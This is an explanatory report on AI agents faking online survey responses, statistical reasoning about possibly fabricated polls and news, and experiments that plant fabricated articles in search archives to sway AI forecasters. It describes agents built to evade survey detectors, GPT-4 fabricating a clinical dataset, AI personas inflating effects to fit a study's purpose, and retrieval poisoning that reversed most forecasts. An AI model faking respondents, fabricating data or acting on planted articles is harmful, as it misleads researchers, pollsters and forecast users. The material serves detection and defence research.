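Early in 2026, Westwood and Samuel Frederick published evidence in PNAS of real contamination by AI responses. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) report in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* that the pair audited one platform and used typing speed and pasting to detect AI. Rothschild and colleagues object that the audit came without its questionnaire, sampling method or analysis code. They also think its estimated rate of AI use is too high, because there is no sign that Westwood and Frederick first took the usual steps to discourage AI use.

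Pasting is an ambiguous signal. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45 per cent of participants tried to copy or paste something on a page with an open question. Some were probably using a chatbot, but people also copy and paste for innocent reasons, and neither action shows that an AI agent took the survey alone.

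### How common AI respondents are

Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, looked for AI agents in online survey samples. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the researchers flagged fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from twelve companies, and about 16 per cent of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. A later abstract lists 13 samples from ten platforms and gives a range of 11 to 16 per cent for Mechanical Turk.

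Prolific funded the study and supplied the detector. In a trial, the detector caught all 125 surveys completed by five AI agents and wrongly flagged none of 124 completed by people. With a sample of that size, the true miss rate for those agents could still be as high as about 2.4 per cent. The detector's performance on agents designed to evade it is more uncertain. Westwood, who declined an invitation to work on the study, points out that outsiders can't check the study's claims because Prolific has not given them access to the detector.

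The flagged responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, while the AI chatbots that Gordon's team tested on the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure. Gordon concludes that most of the flagged responses came from old-fashioned scripted bots. That is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if the detector caught crude programs and missed good ones.

Zhang and colleagues used open methods and, unlike Gordon and colleagues, found noticeable rates of failure on tests for AI agents on several platforms. They first gave twelve tests to 211 people in person to see how often humans fail, and kept the five that best separated people from agents. One recorded typing patterns, and others placed instructions on the page that only a machine would read. In person, 2.4 per cent of people failed at least one of the five, compared with 6 per cent of respondents on Prolific,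 19.6 per cent on Qualtrics' panel and 41 per cent on Mechanical Turk. Chance could explain the gap between the Prolific and in-person figures. On the other platforms, some of the failures probably came from people who looked up or pasted answers.

In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026) looked for people who used chatbots to write their answers. They counted anyone who repeatedly pasted outside text or admitted using AI, and found no browser agents.

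| Study | What it counted | Mechanical Turk | Other platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | Suspected chatbot-written answers | 83.7% of 49 people | 8% of 50 people (Prolific) |
| Gordon and colleagues | Suspected agents | 11–16% | 1% or less |
| Zhang and colleagues | Failure of any of five AI tests | 41% of 100 people | 6% (Prolific) to 19.6% (Qualtrics) |

In all three studies, Mechanical Turk was much worse than the alternatives. Amazon stopped accepting new customers there at the end of July 2026. For the better panels, the evidence suggests that agents make up at most a few per cent of respondents.

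Surveys that anyone can join through a public link have less protection. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a foot care survey launched in September 2025, for which the researchers expected about 60 responses. They received 32 in three weeks, then the total jumped to 2,334 in the fourth. They suspected that AI had generated most of the responses.

Low average rates suggest that few people use agents to earn money from surveys, but they are much weaker evidence that nobody has attacked a particular poll. The eleven fake responses that would reverse a one-point lead are 1.1 per cent of the sample, less than the share of real people who fail Zhang and colleagues' tests. An audit of a whole platform would not detect them, even if they decided a poll's headline result.

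### Attention checks and detectors in 2026

Pollsters had trouble removing false respondents before AI agents were widely available. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, a study for the Pew Research Center, Mercer (2026) found that removing false respondents generally improved the data but that no single method was reliable. According to *Pew finds no simple way to remove bogus respondents from online polls* (2026), the study surveyed 11,114 US adults in November 2024 and tested attention checks, an automated screening service and matching respondents to voter records.

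Traditional attention checks now provide almost no protection against AI agents. For *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control in Online Surveys*, Panda, Chona and colleagues (September 2026) tested three small open models that can run on a single desktop computer. The models finished the survey in most of the 600 attempts, and whenever they finished, they passed the attention checks on its text and image pages. They passed the image check without being able to process images, because the page's code contained descriptions of the pictures. When the researchers removed those descriptions, the models' accuracy on that check fell towards chance. A model that can process images still did well, so this defence is unlikely to last.

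Combining several kinds of check works better than relying on one. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) ran nine AI agents through the same survey 40 times each. Every agent failed at least one check, but no single check caught them all. Some commercial agents could be detected because they pasted text, which the open models never did. The open models cost nothing to run beyond the computer and electricity, while the others cost between 4 cents and $1.81 per survey.

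Zhang and colleagues also asked outside experts to build agents to escape detection. Six agents whose designers knew nothing about the tests all failed. Agents working alone with an improved version of Westwood's instructions also failed every time, which weakens his claim that current detection methods are obsolete. A seventh agent, whose designer knew the tests and could practise on them, passed every test it attempted. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 for every $1 it earned.

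Zhang and colleagues find that cost reassuring, because anyone faking responses for the payment would lose more than five dollars per survey. But someone who wants to change a poll's result does not need to profit from the surveys. Eleven responses at $6.23 each come to about $69, a trivial sum for a campaign or for a trader with a large bet. Learning which tests the pollster uses and getting enough accounts into the sample would be harder. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers keep changing their tests.

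Written answers offer another way to detect AI agents. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) added AI responses to three surveys from before 2020, when the answers were certain to be human. They measured detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random AI response a higher suspicion score than a random human one. A detector that guesses at random scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

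When a model wrote an answer to each question, the best text detectors had an AUROC between about 0.8 and 0.9, where 0.5 is chance. When an agent imitated a particular person through the whole survey, most scores fell to between 0.5 and 0.65. Agents still behaved differently from people. In one survey, they typically answered ten optional questions, while people answered two. Their answers were also more uniform in length, and they rarely gave the one- or two-word replies that people do. A simple score based on four such differences, which needs only five known human responses for comparison, raised the average AUROC from 0.61 to 0.75.

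An AUROC of 0.75 is an improvement but too low to protect a close poll. At a threshold that flagged 5 per cent of real people, the score flagged 27.7 per cent of the agents. Applied to the poll of 1,000 with eleven invented respondents, it would remove about 50 real people and three fakes, and the fabricator could replace the lost fakes by adding a few more. The method also needs several written answers from each respondent, but many election polls consist almost entirely of multiple-choice questions.

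Rilla and Nussberger's team seems to reach the opposite conclusion, because written answers separated agents from humans better than anything else they measured. But they compared each agent's average answer with the average human answer, and two groups can have clearly different averages even when many individual answers look alike. Wang and colleagues instead had to classify one respondent at a time, as a pollster would.

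NORC, a research organisation that runs large US surveys, says its detector for written answers has a precision of more than 99 per cent, meaning that AI wrote nearly all the answers it flags. Such a detector can still miss most AI answers, so the figure doesn't contradict the weak detection results for agents that imitate a particular person.

### Invented research data

A fabricator can also skip the survey and invent the finished data file. In November 2023 Andrea Taloni, Vincenzo Scorcia and Giuseppe Giannaccare reported in *JAMA Ophthalmology* that they had used GPT-4, with a tool that let it run code, to create a false clinical data set comparing two operations for keratoconus, an eye disease. They asked for data showing that one operation gave better results, and GPT-4 produced records for 300 invented patients that showed this. Genuine trials had found the two operations about equally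 effective.

The journal *Nature* asked Jack Wilkinson and Zewen Lu of the University of Manchester to examine the file, and they found clear signs of fabrication. Many patients' names did not match their recorded sex. Eyesight before the operation was not correlated with eyesight afterwards, although the two are usually related in real patients. Too many ages ended in 7 or 8. If final digits were evenly spread, about 60 of 300 ages would end in 7 or 8, with a standard deviation of about 7, so a count of 90, for example, would be very unlikely by chance.

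Newer methods can avoid the missing correlations. Westwood's program does this by inventing one person at a time and keeping track of that person's earlier answers. In his experiments, average monthly rent rose from $591 in the lowest income group to $2,154 in the highest. But the data can also be unnaturally consistent, which Westwood suggests checking for. On one personality scale, the agreement between answers to related questions reached 0.99 out of a possible 1.

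An AI model can also invent responses that support a researcher's theory without being instructed to. Westwood used AI personas to repeat an experiment on whether Americans are more willing to attack a non-democracy than a democracy. Among human respondents in an earlier study, 50 per cent supported a strike on a non-democracy and 41 per cent supported one on a democracy, a gap of 9 points. Among the AI personas, the figures were 57 and 23 per cent, a gap of 34 points. When asked, the model correctly guessed the study's purpose in more than 84 per cent of trials. An AI evaluator that judged such a study by the size and statistical significance of its effect would rate the contaminated version above the genuine one.

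Most of these checks require the individual records, as FiftyPlusOne's check of Wedgewood did. By the time of that check, the firm had appeared in AI platforms' answers about 15 midterm races, according to *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026). An AI forecaster that finds only a headline and a table of percentages can't examine final digits, correlations or respondent numbers.

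## How far should a report move a forecaster who knows it may be fabricated?

A forecaster who can't inspect the data behind a report still has to decide how much to change her forecast. She can use probability theory to calculate this exactly if she can estimate how likely it is that someone would have published the same report even if it were false.

### A fact and a report of a fact

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change a probability. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.3 corresponds to odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. The rule is:

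new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 does not change the forecast. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

Suppose a forecaster gives candidate A a 0.3 probability of withdrawing before election day. A local news site then reports that A has told staff the campaign is over. The forecaster has learned only that the site published this story. If she had heard A say it, the likelihood ratio would be very large, because candidates who intend to stay rarely tell their staff they are leaving.

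Legal scholars call this kind of problem cascaded inference. *Formal and empirical research on cascaded inference in jurisprudence* gives the example of a witness of doubtful credibility who places the defendant at the scene of a crime. A juror has to judge first whether the defendant was there, and then how strongly being there suggests guilt. Doubt about whether the defendant was there weakens the inference to guilt, however incriminating that would be.

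DNA evidence shows how large the effect can be. Thompson, Taroni and Aitken (2003), in *How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA Evidence*, point out that juries usually hear how rare a DNA profile is but seldom how often laboratories report a match by mistake. If one person in a billion has the profile, a true match has a likelihood ratio of a billion. If the laboratory wrongly reports a match in one of every 1,000 comparisons, a reported match has a ratio of only about 1,000. When the police found the suspect by searching a large database and have little other evidence, the odds that the suspect is the source might be 1 to 1,000 before the test and only even after a reported match.

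### Adding a fabricator to the calculation

The same reasoning applies to a news report that someone may have invented. Let g1 be the probability that a genuine report appears if the claim is true, and g0 the probability that one appears if the claim is false, for instance because a reporter misunderstood a source. Let a be the probability that a fabricator publishes such a report, whether or not the claim is true. Assume that the fabricator acts independently of the genuine press and that the forecaster can't tell genuine reports from fabricated ones.

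She sees no report only if both the genuine press and the fabricator stay silent. If the claim is true, the probability of that is (1 − g1)(1 − a), so the probability of seeing a report is 1 − (1 − g1)(1 − a). The same steps with g0 give the probability of a report if the claim is false. Dividing the first by the second gives:

likelihood ratio = [1 − (1 − g1)(1 − a)] / [1 − (1 − g0)(1 − a)]

For the withdrawal story, let g1 be 0.6 and g0 be 0.05. Without fabricators, the ratio is 0.6/0.05 = 12, and the forecast rises from 0.3 to 0.84. If a = 0.2, the numerator becomes 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68 and the denominator becomes 1 − 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.24. The ratio drops to 2.8, and the forecast rises only to 0.55.

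| Probability of fabrication (a) | Likelihood ratio | Highest possible ratio (1/a) | Forecast after the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | no limit | 0.84 |
| 0.01 | 10.2 | 100 | 0.81 |
| 0.05 | 6.4 | 20 | 0.73 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 5 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.40 |

Fabrication weakens a report as evidence mainly by making reports of false claims more likely. If the claim is false, a fabricator with a = 0.2 raises the probability of a report from 0.05 to 0.24, nearly five times as high. If the claim is true, the probability rises only from 0.6 to 0.68, because a genuine report was already likely. Fabrication does the most harm where honest reporting is most accurate, because a source that seldom makes mistakes has a small g0, and even a small a is large by comparison.

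When a is 0.2, the chance that no genuine report lies behind the story is about 0.42, so a is not the probability that this particular report is fake. Thompson and colleagues describe a similar confusion about laboratory errors, which they call the false positive fallacy. People assume that if a laboratory wrongly reports a match in 1 per cent of the cases where there is none, a reported match must be 99 per cent certain. For a suspect whose profile had a one in 1,000 chance of matching, the correct figure is about 10 per cent.

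The third column of the table follows from the formula. The denominator, a + g0(1 − a), can't be smaller than a, and the numerator can't exceed 1, so the likelihood ratio never exceeds 1/a, however striking the report is. If a is 0.2, a report can multiply the odds by at most five, and a forecaster who starts at 0.3 shouldn't go above 0.68. Exact figures or named witnesses raise that limit only if they make the report harder to fabricate, which lowers a.

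Knapp and Stelzeneder (2026), in *The impact of misinformation on consumer choices*, ran an experiment in which the likelihood ratio was exactly 1/a. They gave 200 people an envelope each. Half the envelopes contained $5 and always carried a label saying so. The other half were empty, but the people holding them could choose the same label, and earned $3 if the recipient opened the envelope. Of the people with empty envelopes, 57 per cent lied. The label's likelihood ratio was therefore 1/0.57, or about 1.75, and it raised the probability of finding $5 from 0.5 to 0.64.

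The receivers found this hard to use. Knapp and Stelzeneder asked each of them to price the envelope and, separately, a lottery ticket with the same chance of winning, and the two prices differed by 77 cents on average. Telling receivers the exact share of liars did not significantly reduce the gap, and neither did adding a tool that did the calculation for them. The study had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting improvements as large as those it estimated, so it could easily have missed a real benefit.

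A similar limit applies to reports that state a probability. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) considers a report that puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. If the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and the risk in that case is one in 1,000, the overall risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the stated figure. A forecaster given an extreme number in a report that may be fabricated needs to account for the chance of fabrication in the same way.

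The formula also assumes that the fabricator is equally likely to publish whether the claim is true or false. Someone who knows that A is staying in the race has more reason to invent a withdrawal than someone who knows that A is about to leave. If the fabricator publishes only when the claim is false, with probability 0.2, the ratio is 0.6/0.24 = 2.5, a little below 2.8. But if that probability is 0.7, the ratio falls to 0.84, and the report should slightly lower the forecast.

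### Five reports from one origin

Suppose four more sites copy the withdrawal story from the first. If they would have copied it whether or not it was true, the copies have a likelihood ratio of 1, and the forecast should stay at 0.55. A forecaster who treats the five reports as independent multiplies the odds by 2.8 five times, for a combined ratio of more than 170, and ends up with a forecast near 0.99.

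A copied story adds some evidence if the outlet checks it before publishing. An outlet that first calls a candidate's campaign, for example, will drop more false stories than true ones. The outlets that repeated Median Strategies' Los Angeles poll all relied on the firm's own memo, so the repetition added almost no evidence.

Treating overlapping sources as independent is called correlation neglect. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested it by paying people to accurately estimate an unknown number from computer-generated clues. In one round, four computers gave the clues 12, 9, 10 and 0, whose average is 7.75. One group saw all four clues. Another saw the 12 and the figures 10.5, 11 and 6 from three "intermediaries", who had each averaged the 12 with one of the other clues.

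The second group knew how the intermediaries worked and could have recovered the original clues with simple arithmetic. Someone who ignored the overlap and averaged the four visible numbers would answer 9.88, because that average counts the 12 several times. In that round, the median answer was 9.2 in the second group and 8 in the group that saw the original clues.

Enke and Zimmermann scored each person's answers on a scale where 0 means fully correcting for the overlap and 1 means ignoring it. Over ten rounds, the median score was 0.68 when clues overlapped and 0.05 when they didn't. Tripling the payment barely changed the median for overlapping clues, which was 0.65. The group was divided, with some people correcting fully and many not correcting at all.

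Further versions of the experiment showed that people could do the arithmetic and were willing to correct a number they knew was distorted, but did not notice the double counting unless something drew their attention to it. When the intermediaries multiplied their clues by 1.5 instead of averaging them, nearly everyone undid the distortion. The median score fell to 0.09 when participants got a short hint to think carefully about what the intermediaries did.

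These participants had a diagram showing who had received which clue. The task is harder outside the laboratory, because a news reader usually has to guess which outlets share a source. In an earlier version of the paper, Enke and Zimmermann also gave people two newspaper articles about overlapping forecasts of German economic growth, and found the same error.

Someone who controls several outlets can exploit correlation neglect without making any single outlet less accurate. In *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin study an owner whose readers correctly judge how informative each outlet is but overlook the connections between outlets. The owner's best strategy is to make bad news appear in all the outlets at once and to spread good news across different occasions. A forecaster who rated each outlet separately by its past accuracy would not detect this strategy.

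### Unreliable and partly dependent witnesses

So far the forecaster's trust in a source has been fixed, but a report can also change it. In *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), Bovens and Hartmann give the best-known philosophical account of how belief in a claim and trust in its source should change together. In their model, a reliable source reports a claim if and only if it is true, while an unreliable source reports it with some fixed probability whether or not it is true.

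Suppose, as an example, that a claim has a probability of 0.1, each source has an even chance of being reliable, and an unreliable source asserts the claim half the time. One report raises the probability of the claim to 0.25. It also lowers the probability that the source is reliable from 0.5 to 0.17, because the source has asserted something improbable. A second independent source making the same report raises the first source's probability of being reliable to 0.33, and a third raises it to 0.5. After four independent reports, the claim has a probability of 0.9 and each source has a 0.6 probability of being reliable. Four copies of one report would leave those probabilities at 0.25 for the claim and 0.17 for the source.

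Jens Koed Madsen and colleagues tested whether people revise their trust in this way. Participants trusted a source less when it supported an unlikely claim, and more as other sources agreed with it. Their trust fell again when they learned that the sources had trained in the same school of thought. People can therefore allow for shared origins when told about them, which fits the effect of Enke and Zimmermann's hint.

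*Solving the Riddle of Coherence* treats coherence, roughly how well a set of statements fits together, as raising confidence in the statements when they come from independent and partially reliable sources. But a fabricator can write five articles that fit together perfectly, so their coherence is no evidence that they are true.

The model also implies that two reports from one source can sometimes be stronger evidence than two reports from different sources. Suppose each source has a 30 per cent chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one asserts the claim only 10 per cent of the time. Two reports then have a combined likelihood ratio of about 28 if they come from different sources and about 44 if they come from the same one. A source that answers at random would seldom give the same unusual answer twice, so repetition suggests that it is reliable. This holds only if an unreliable source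 answers independently each time. When a fabricator deliberately repeats a claim, the second report adds no evidence.

Even when witnesses are separate, more agreement can make their evidence less convincing. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses police line-ups in which a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52 per cent of the time and an innocent one 13 per cent of the time. It also assumes a 1 per cent chance that the police ran the line-up badly, in which case each witness picks the suspect 90 per cent of the time, guilty or not. Starting from even odds, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94 per cent after three unanimous witnesses. It falls to about 59 per cent after ten, because ten correct identifications in a row would be so rare in a fair line-up that a biased one becomes a serious alternative. The paper compares this to a rule in ancient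 Jewish law that required a court to acquit a defendant it had unanimously found guilty of a capital crime.

A fabricator, like a badly run line-up, can make unanimous reports weak evidence. Suppose five outlets investigate the withdrawal story independently, each with g1 at 0.6 and g0 at 0.05, and there is a 0.2 probability that a fabricator plants the story in all five. If the withdrawal is true, the chance that all five would genuinely report it is only 0.6⁵, about 0.08. The likelihood ratio when all five carry the story is therefore 1.3, which raises the forecast from 0.3 to 0.36. A forecaster who saw the story in one outlet and didn't check the others would have gone to 0.55.

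This result assumes that outlets work independently, which newsrooms seldom do. A true story about a well-known candidate soon appears everywhere, so unanimous coverage isn't suspicious. The argument applies better to polls. If several firms' polls agree more closely than chance allows, as some of Research 2000's own series did, they probably share a source or a flaw.

### Evidence chosen by an interested party

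When a campaign publishes only the best of its five private polls, a forecaster can correct for the selection. If each poll has 1,000 respondents, giving a standard error of about 3.2 points on the lead, the best of the five will on average overstate the true lead by about 3.7 points. A published lead of four points is therefore about what the forecaster should expect if the race is tied. To make this correction, the forecaster has to know or guess how many polls the campaign held back.

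Silence can be informative too. In 1981 the economist Paul Milgrom analysed people who can hide evidence but can't forge it. Suppose everyone knows that a campaign has a poll, and a forecaster thinks any lead between −10 and +10 points is equally likely. If only campaigns that are ahead publish, a silent campaign must be behind, by five points on average. A campaign that trails by two points would then look better if it published. Once such campaigns publish, the silent ones look even worse, so more of them have reason to publish. Eventually all but the very weakest do, and the forecaster can treat silence as the worst possible news. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) extended the analysis to decision makers who hear from several parties with competing interests.

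The conclusion is much weaker when the campaign may not have a poll. If there is a 50% chance that it has one, a campaign that trails by more than about 1.7 points can withhold its poll, and the forecaster can't distinguish it from a campaign that has none. When no poll is published, the forecaster then lowers the estimate of the campaign's lead only from 0 to −1.7 points.

When polls are easy to fabricate, a trailing campaign no longer has to choose between publishing a bad poll and staying silent, because it can publish an invented lead. The 1/a ceiling then applies to any poll the campaign releases. Silence also becomes weaker evidence that a campaign is trailing, since some of the campaigns with the most to hide have published fakes instead.

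People often overlook information they have not seen, even when nothing is fabricated. In the experiments in *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2017), some participants corrected fully for missing information, but many formed beliefs as though the evidence they saw were all there was.

### The follow-up that never came

A true story usually produces more evidence. If A has told staff that the campaign is over, other reporters will call them, and the campaign will have to confirm or deny the story. Suppose the probability of independent confirmation within two days is 0.9 if A is leaving and 0.05 if not. If two days pass without confirmation, the likelihood ratio for that silence is 0.1/0.95, or about 0.11. The forecast, which had risen to 0.55 with a at 0.2, then falls to 0.11, well below the original 0.3.

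Weak evidence can also count against a claim when stronger evidence would have been easy to get. Psychologists have found that people sometimes become less convinced of a claim after seeing weak evidence for it, and have generally regarded this as a mistake. *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence* (2022) shows that this reaction can be correct under Bayes' rule. When many people care about a claim and could easily produce strong support for it if it were true, seeing only weak support suggests that they failed to find anything better.

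A lack of confirmation is weaker evidence against a report when few people could have followed it up. If a report says that a village near the Ukrainian front line has been captured, the probability of independent confirmation within two days might be only 0.2 even if the report is true. The probability of no confirmation is then 0.8 if the report is true, compared with 0.95 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.95 = 0.84, which would lower a forecast of 0.55 only to about 0.51. Fabricated stories about poorly covered events therefore remain plausible for longer.

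### Estimating the probability of fabrication

Every calculation above depends on a, which nobody has measured for polls or news reports. Known fakes aren't enough to estimate it, because they leave out undetected ones and a rate also requires a count of genuine reports. For the withdrawal story, a forecaster who knew only that a was between 0.05 and 0.5 couldn't rule out any forecast from 0.73 down to 0.40.

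A forecaster who is unsure of a can use her average estimate of it for a single report, because both lines of the formula are linear in a. If she thinks a is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4, she should treat the report exactly as if a were 0.2. With several reports, she can't apply the average to each one separately, because a fabricator who produced the first probably produced the others.

Forensic scientists face a similar problem. Thompson and colleagues say the best way to learn a laboratory's error rate is to send it samples with known answers without revealing that they are a test. A study for the US National Institute of Justice estimated that two such tests a year at each of 150 laboratories would cost between $450,000 and about $3 million. The study's directors recommended postponing the programme while cheaper alternatives were tried. Even a reliable average error rate would not establish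 the risk of error in a particular case, which depends on how the laboratory handled that sample.

A measured rate can also go out of date when the people it describes change their behaviour. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility of forensic pattern-matching evidence* models fingerprint examiners who declare a match when two prints are similar enough. At the threshold estimated from an earlier study of examiners, a declared match has a likelihood ratio of about 500. If examiners accept moderately less similarity, the ratio falls to 38.7, even though their skill and the wording of their reports have not changed.

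Fabricators have stronger reasons to change their behaviour. In Knapp and Stelzeneder's pilot study, 73 per cent of the senders with empty envelopes lied when a successful lie paid $5, compared with 57 per cent when it paid $3. The difference could be due to chance, but it is in the direction their model predicts. The model also predicts more lying when receivers are readier to believe the senders. An estimate of a from years when fake polls were expensive and earned nothing is therefore likely to be too low for a race in which a language model can write the poll and a fabricator can profit from it on a prediction market.

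## How far does one fabricated article move an AI forecaster?

If there is a one-in-five chance that someone planted the story about candidate A's withdrawal, the story should move a forecast only from 0.3 to 0.55. An AI forecaster reads the passages its search returns and gives a number without doing this calculation. Two teams have measured how far that number moves when one passage is fabricated. In September 2026, Lu and Zhang tested forecasters built on small open models. That November, Zhang and Stadie tested five recent models from five companies, along with their own rebuilt versions of the AIA Forecaster and the Grok system.

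A planted article matters only if the search finds it and the model then follows it. Exposure is the share of runs in which the article reaches the model. Both teams measured the article's effect after that by the reversal rate, which is the share of forecasts initially opposed to the fabricator's direction that moved to the fabricator's side. The two sides are above and below 0.5 for a yes-or-no question, and up and down for a share price. The measure is crude because it counts a move from 0.49 to 0.51 as a reversal but not a move from 0.05 to 0.45.

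### How the two teams set up their tests

Lu and Zhang took 500 ForecastBench questions whose answers were already known, two thirds of them from Polymarket, and collected 17.4 million news articles from about 10,600 publishers. Their forecasters could read only articles from the 60 days before the forecast date. The team dated each article by when a web crawler collected it, because some publishers' dates were as late as 2029 and a wrong date could let a forecaster read about the outcome. A language model then wrote false news articles that supported one answer to each question.

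Lu and Zhang's two controls show that forecasts also move without false articles. When they ran their basic forecaster twice, 12 per cent of forecasts crossed 0.5 by chance. Adding five balanced articles on the topic pushed 30 per cent of the low forecasts above 0.5 and 17 per cent of the high ones below it. Small models seem to treat any extra coverage of an event as a sign that it will happen.

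Zhang and Stadie used 183 questions about share prices and 308 prediction-market questions about sports, politics and economic releases, all from 2026. Most of the stock questions asked for a company's return over one or five days. Each archive held about 2,900 to 4,500 short passages of genuine news from the previous two weeks. The models had no knowledge of the period, and when asked about 20 events from it, every model answered "unknown" each time. The team chose the direction of each false article in advance, and on prediction-market questions the article usually supported the outcome that traders thought less likely.

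A model outside the test wrote the articles, and one of the researchers reviewed them all. The stock experiment used only articles that had also moved a separate screening model in the intended direction, so an unscreened article would probably be somewhat less persuasive. For the market questions, the team recorded the screening results but kept the articles that failed.

### What happens once the model reads the article

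To isolate the effect of reading, Zhang and Stadie placed the false article above four genuine passages and compared the resulting forecasts with several controls. In the table, a "decision" is the action a user would take from the forecast. For a stock, the decision is up, down or no call (a predicted move too small to act on). For a market question, it is yes or no.

| Test | Stock questions | Market questions |
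|---|---|---|
| Reversal after reading the false article | 82% | 74% |
| Reversal without it | 17% (second clean run) | 5% (search did not find it) |
| Decisions changed by the false article | 64% | 52% |
| Decisions changed by a genuine article in the same place | 22% | 17% |

Sampling noise therefore explains only a small part of the effect. Reversal rates for individual models ranged from 75 to 97 per cent on stocks, where Grok 4.20 had the highest rate, and from 73 to 77 per cent on market questions. Rates on market questions varied more by topic than by model. False articles reversed 88 per cent of opposing forecasts about politics and 83 per cent of those about economic releases, but only 51 per cent of those about sports.

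Zhang and Stadie chose genuine articles from recent news that the forecaster had not already retrieved, while each false article reported a dramatic event written to bear on one question. The gap between their effects shows that the content of the claim moves the forecast, and not just the arrival of another document. It doesn't show that models believe false claims more readily than true ones. A real report of an equally dramatic event might have moved the forecasts just as far, and it should have, because forecasters are supposed to react to important news.

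Lu and Zhang relied on their search to find the false articles, and it retrieved most of them. A single false article supporting "yes" moved 56 per cent of the low forecasts above 0.5 and raised the average probability by 0.13. This result has no matching control, because they added balanced articles only in sets of five. Five false articles moved 74 per cent of the low forecasts above 0.5, which was 44 percentage points more than five balanced articles did.

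Some forecasts moved much further than any sensible allowance for fabrication would justify. The basic forecaster gave a probability of 0.15 that the cryptocurrency company Tether would become insolvent in 2025. After five false articles about missing reserves, it gave 0.95, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 108. The ratio can't exceed 1/a, where a is the chance of someone planting such a set of articles, so the new forecast would be reasonable only if a was below 1 per cent. Lu and Zhang picked this case as one of the largest shifts, so it is not typical, but similar articles moved the same forecaster from 0.15 to 0.85 on whether China would lift its ban on Bitcoin.

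The effect was weaker for more distant events. Zhang and Stadie repeated their test on ForecastBench questions about the same stocks' prices 7 and 30 days ahead. The false article reversed 72 per cent of opposing forecasts at 7 days and 54 per cent at 30. Lu and Zhang similarly found the smallest effect on questions from Metaculus, which tend to run longer and have more detailed rules for deciding the answer.

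### Why a thorough search finds more planted articles

In the second half of their experiment, Zhang and Stadie added the false article to the archive and let each system search as usual. Five simple forecasters read only a few passages from the archive, and four of them found the article in 2 to 4 per cent of runs. The fifth, which they call the hybrid, matched keywords as well as general meaning and then re-ranked the results with another model. It found the article in 15 per cent of runs overall, and in 17 per cent on the 60 questions that the team also gave to the two rebuilt systems.

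On those 60 questions, at least one of the AIA Forecaster's ten agents found the article in 88 per cent of runs, and at least one of the Grok system's eight forecasts did so in 90 per cent. Both systems search far more often, and the AIA agents can make up to 60 searches between them per question. If each search independently had a 17 per cent chance of finding the article, twelve searches would find it 89 per cent of the time. Real searches overlap, so reaching that rate would take more than twelve, but both systems can make many more.

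The variety of the searches matters as well as their number. One agent might look for a company's earnings, another for lawsuits and a third for what its competitors are doing. An article about a large fine could be the best match for the lawsuit search even if it is a poor match for the earnings search.

In one run, the Grok system predicted that Disney's shares would rise by 1.4 per cent over five days, and seven of its eight forecasts were for a rise. Zhang and Stadie then added to the archive an article about an invented $2.5 billion fine from the Federal Trade Commission. The system found the article through its own searches and predicted a fall of 2.4 per cent, with seven of the eight forecasts now negative.

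Reading more also dilutes the false article. Each AIA agent or Grok run received it among about 22 passages, while a simple forecaster received it among five. When Zhang and Stadie made sure that every part of the system received the article, the AIA Forecaster reversed 54 per cent of the stock forecasts that had opposed the article, while simple forecasters using the same models reversed 80 per cent. Most of that protection came from the extra reading inside each agent, and averaging the ten agents added little. The protection almost disappeared when Grok 4.20 was the underlying model, with the AIA design reversing 96 per cent and the Grok design 93 per cent.

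The supervisor in the AIA design did not help much either. In the 180 runs where the system did its own searching, the supervisor replaced the agents' average 15 times. In 11 of those 15 runs, it moved the forecast towards the false article, which the supervisor's own searches had also found.

In the next table, the first figure in each cell is how often the system found the article, and the second is the share of opposing forecasts that reversed. The AIA results pool three models, and the Grok system ran on Grok 4.20.

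| Topic | Single search (hybrid) | AIA Forecaster | Grok system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 17% found, 33% reversed | 88% found, 33% reversed | 90% found, 41% reversed |
| Sports | 23% found, 16% reversed | 88% found, 22% reversed | 85% found, 26% reversed |
| Politics | 33% found, 31% reversed | 98% found, 63% reversed | 97% found, 74% reversed |
| Economic releases | 28% found, 30% reversed | 89% found, 46% reversed | 83% found, 57% reversed |

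On stocks, the single search and the AIA Forecaster both reversed 33 per cent of opposing forecasts, but the article accounts for more of the AIA Forecaster's reversals. A single stock forecast is often close to zero and easily changes sign, so about 20 per cent of opposing forecasts reversed even when the search missed the article. Averaging removes much of this noise. When Zhang and Stadie re-ran a system that takes the median of eight forecasts, only 9 per cent reversed.

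Finding the article also may not change the final answer. The Grok system averages eight forecasts, and it counts as having found the article even if only one of the eight runs turned it up. One changed forecast may not be enough to reverse the mean. This helps explain why the system reversed 93 per cent of stock forecasts when every run had the article but only 41 per cent when it searched for itself.

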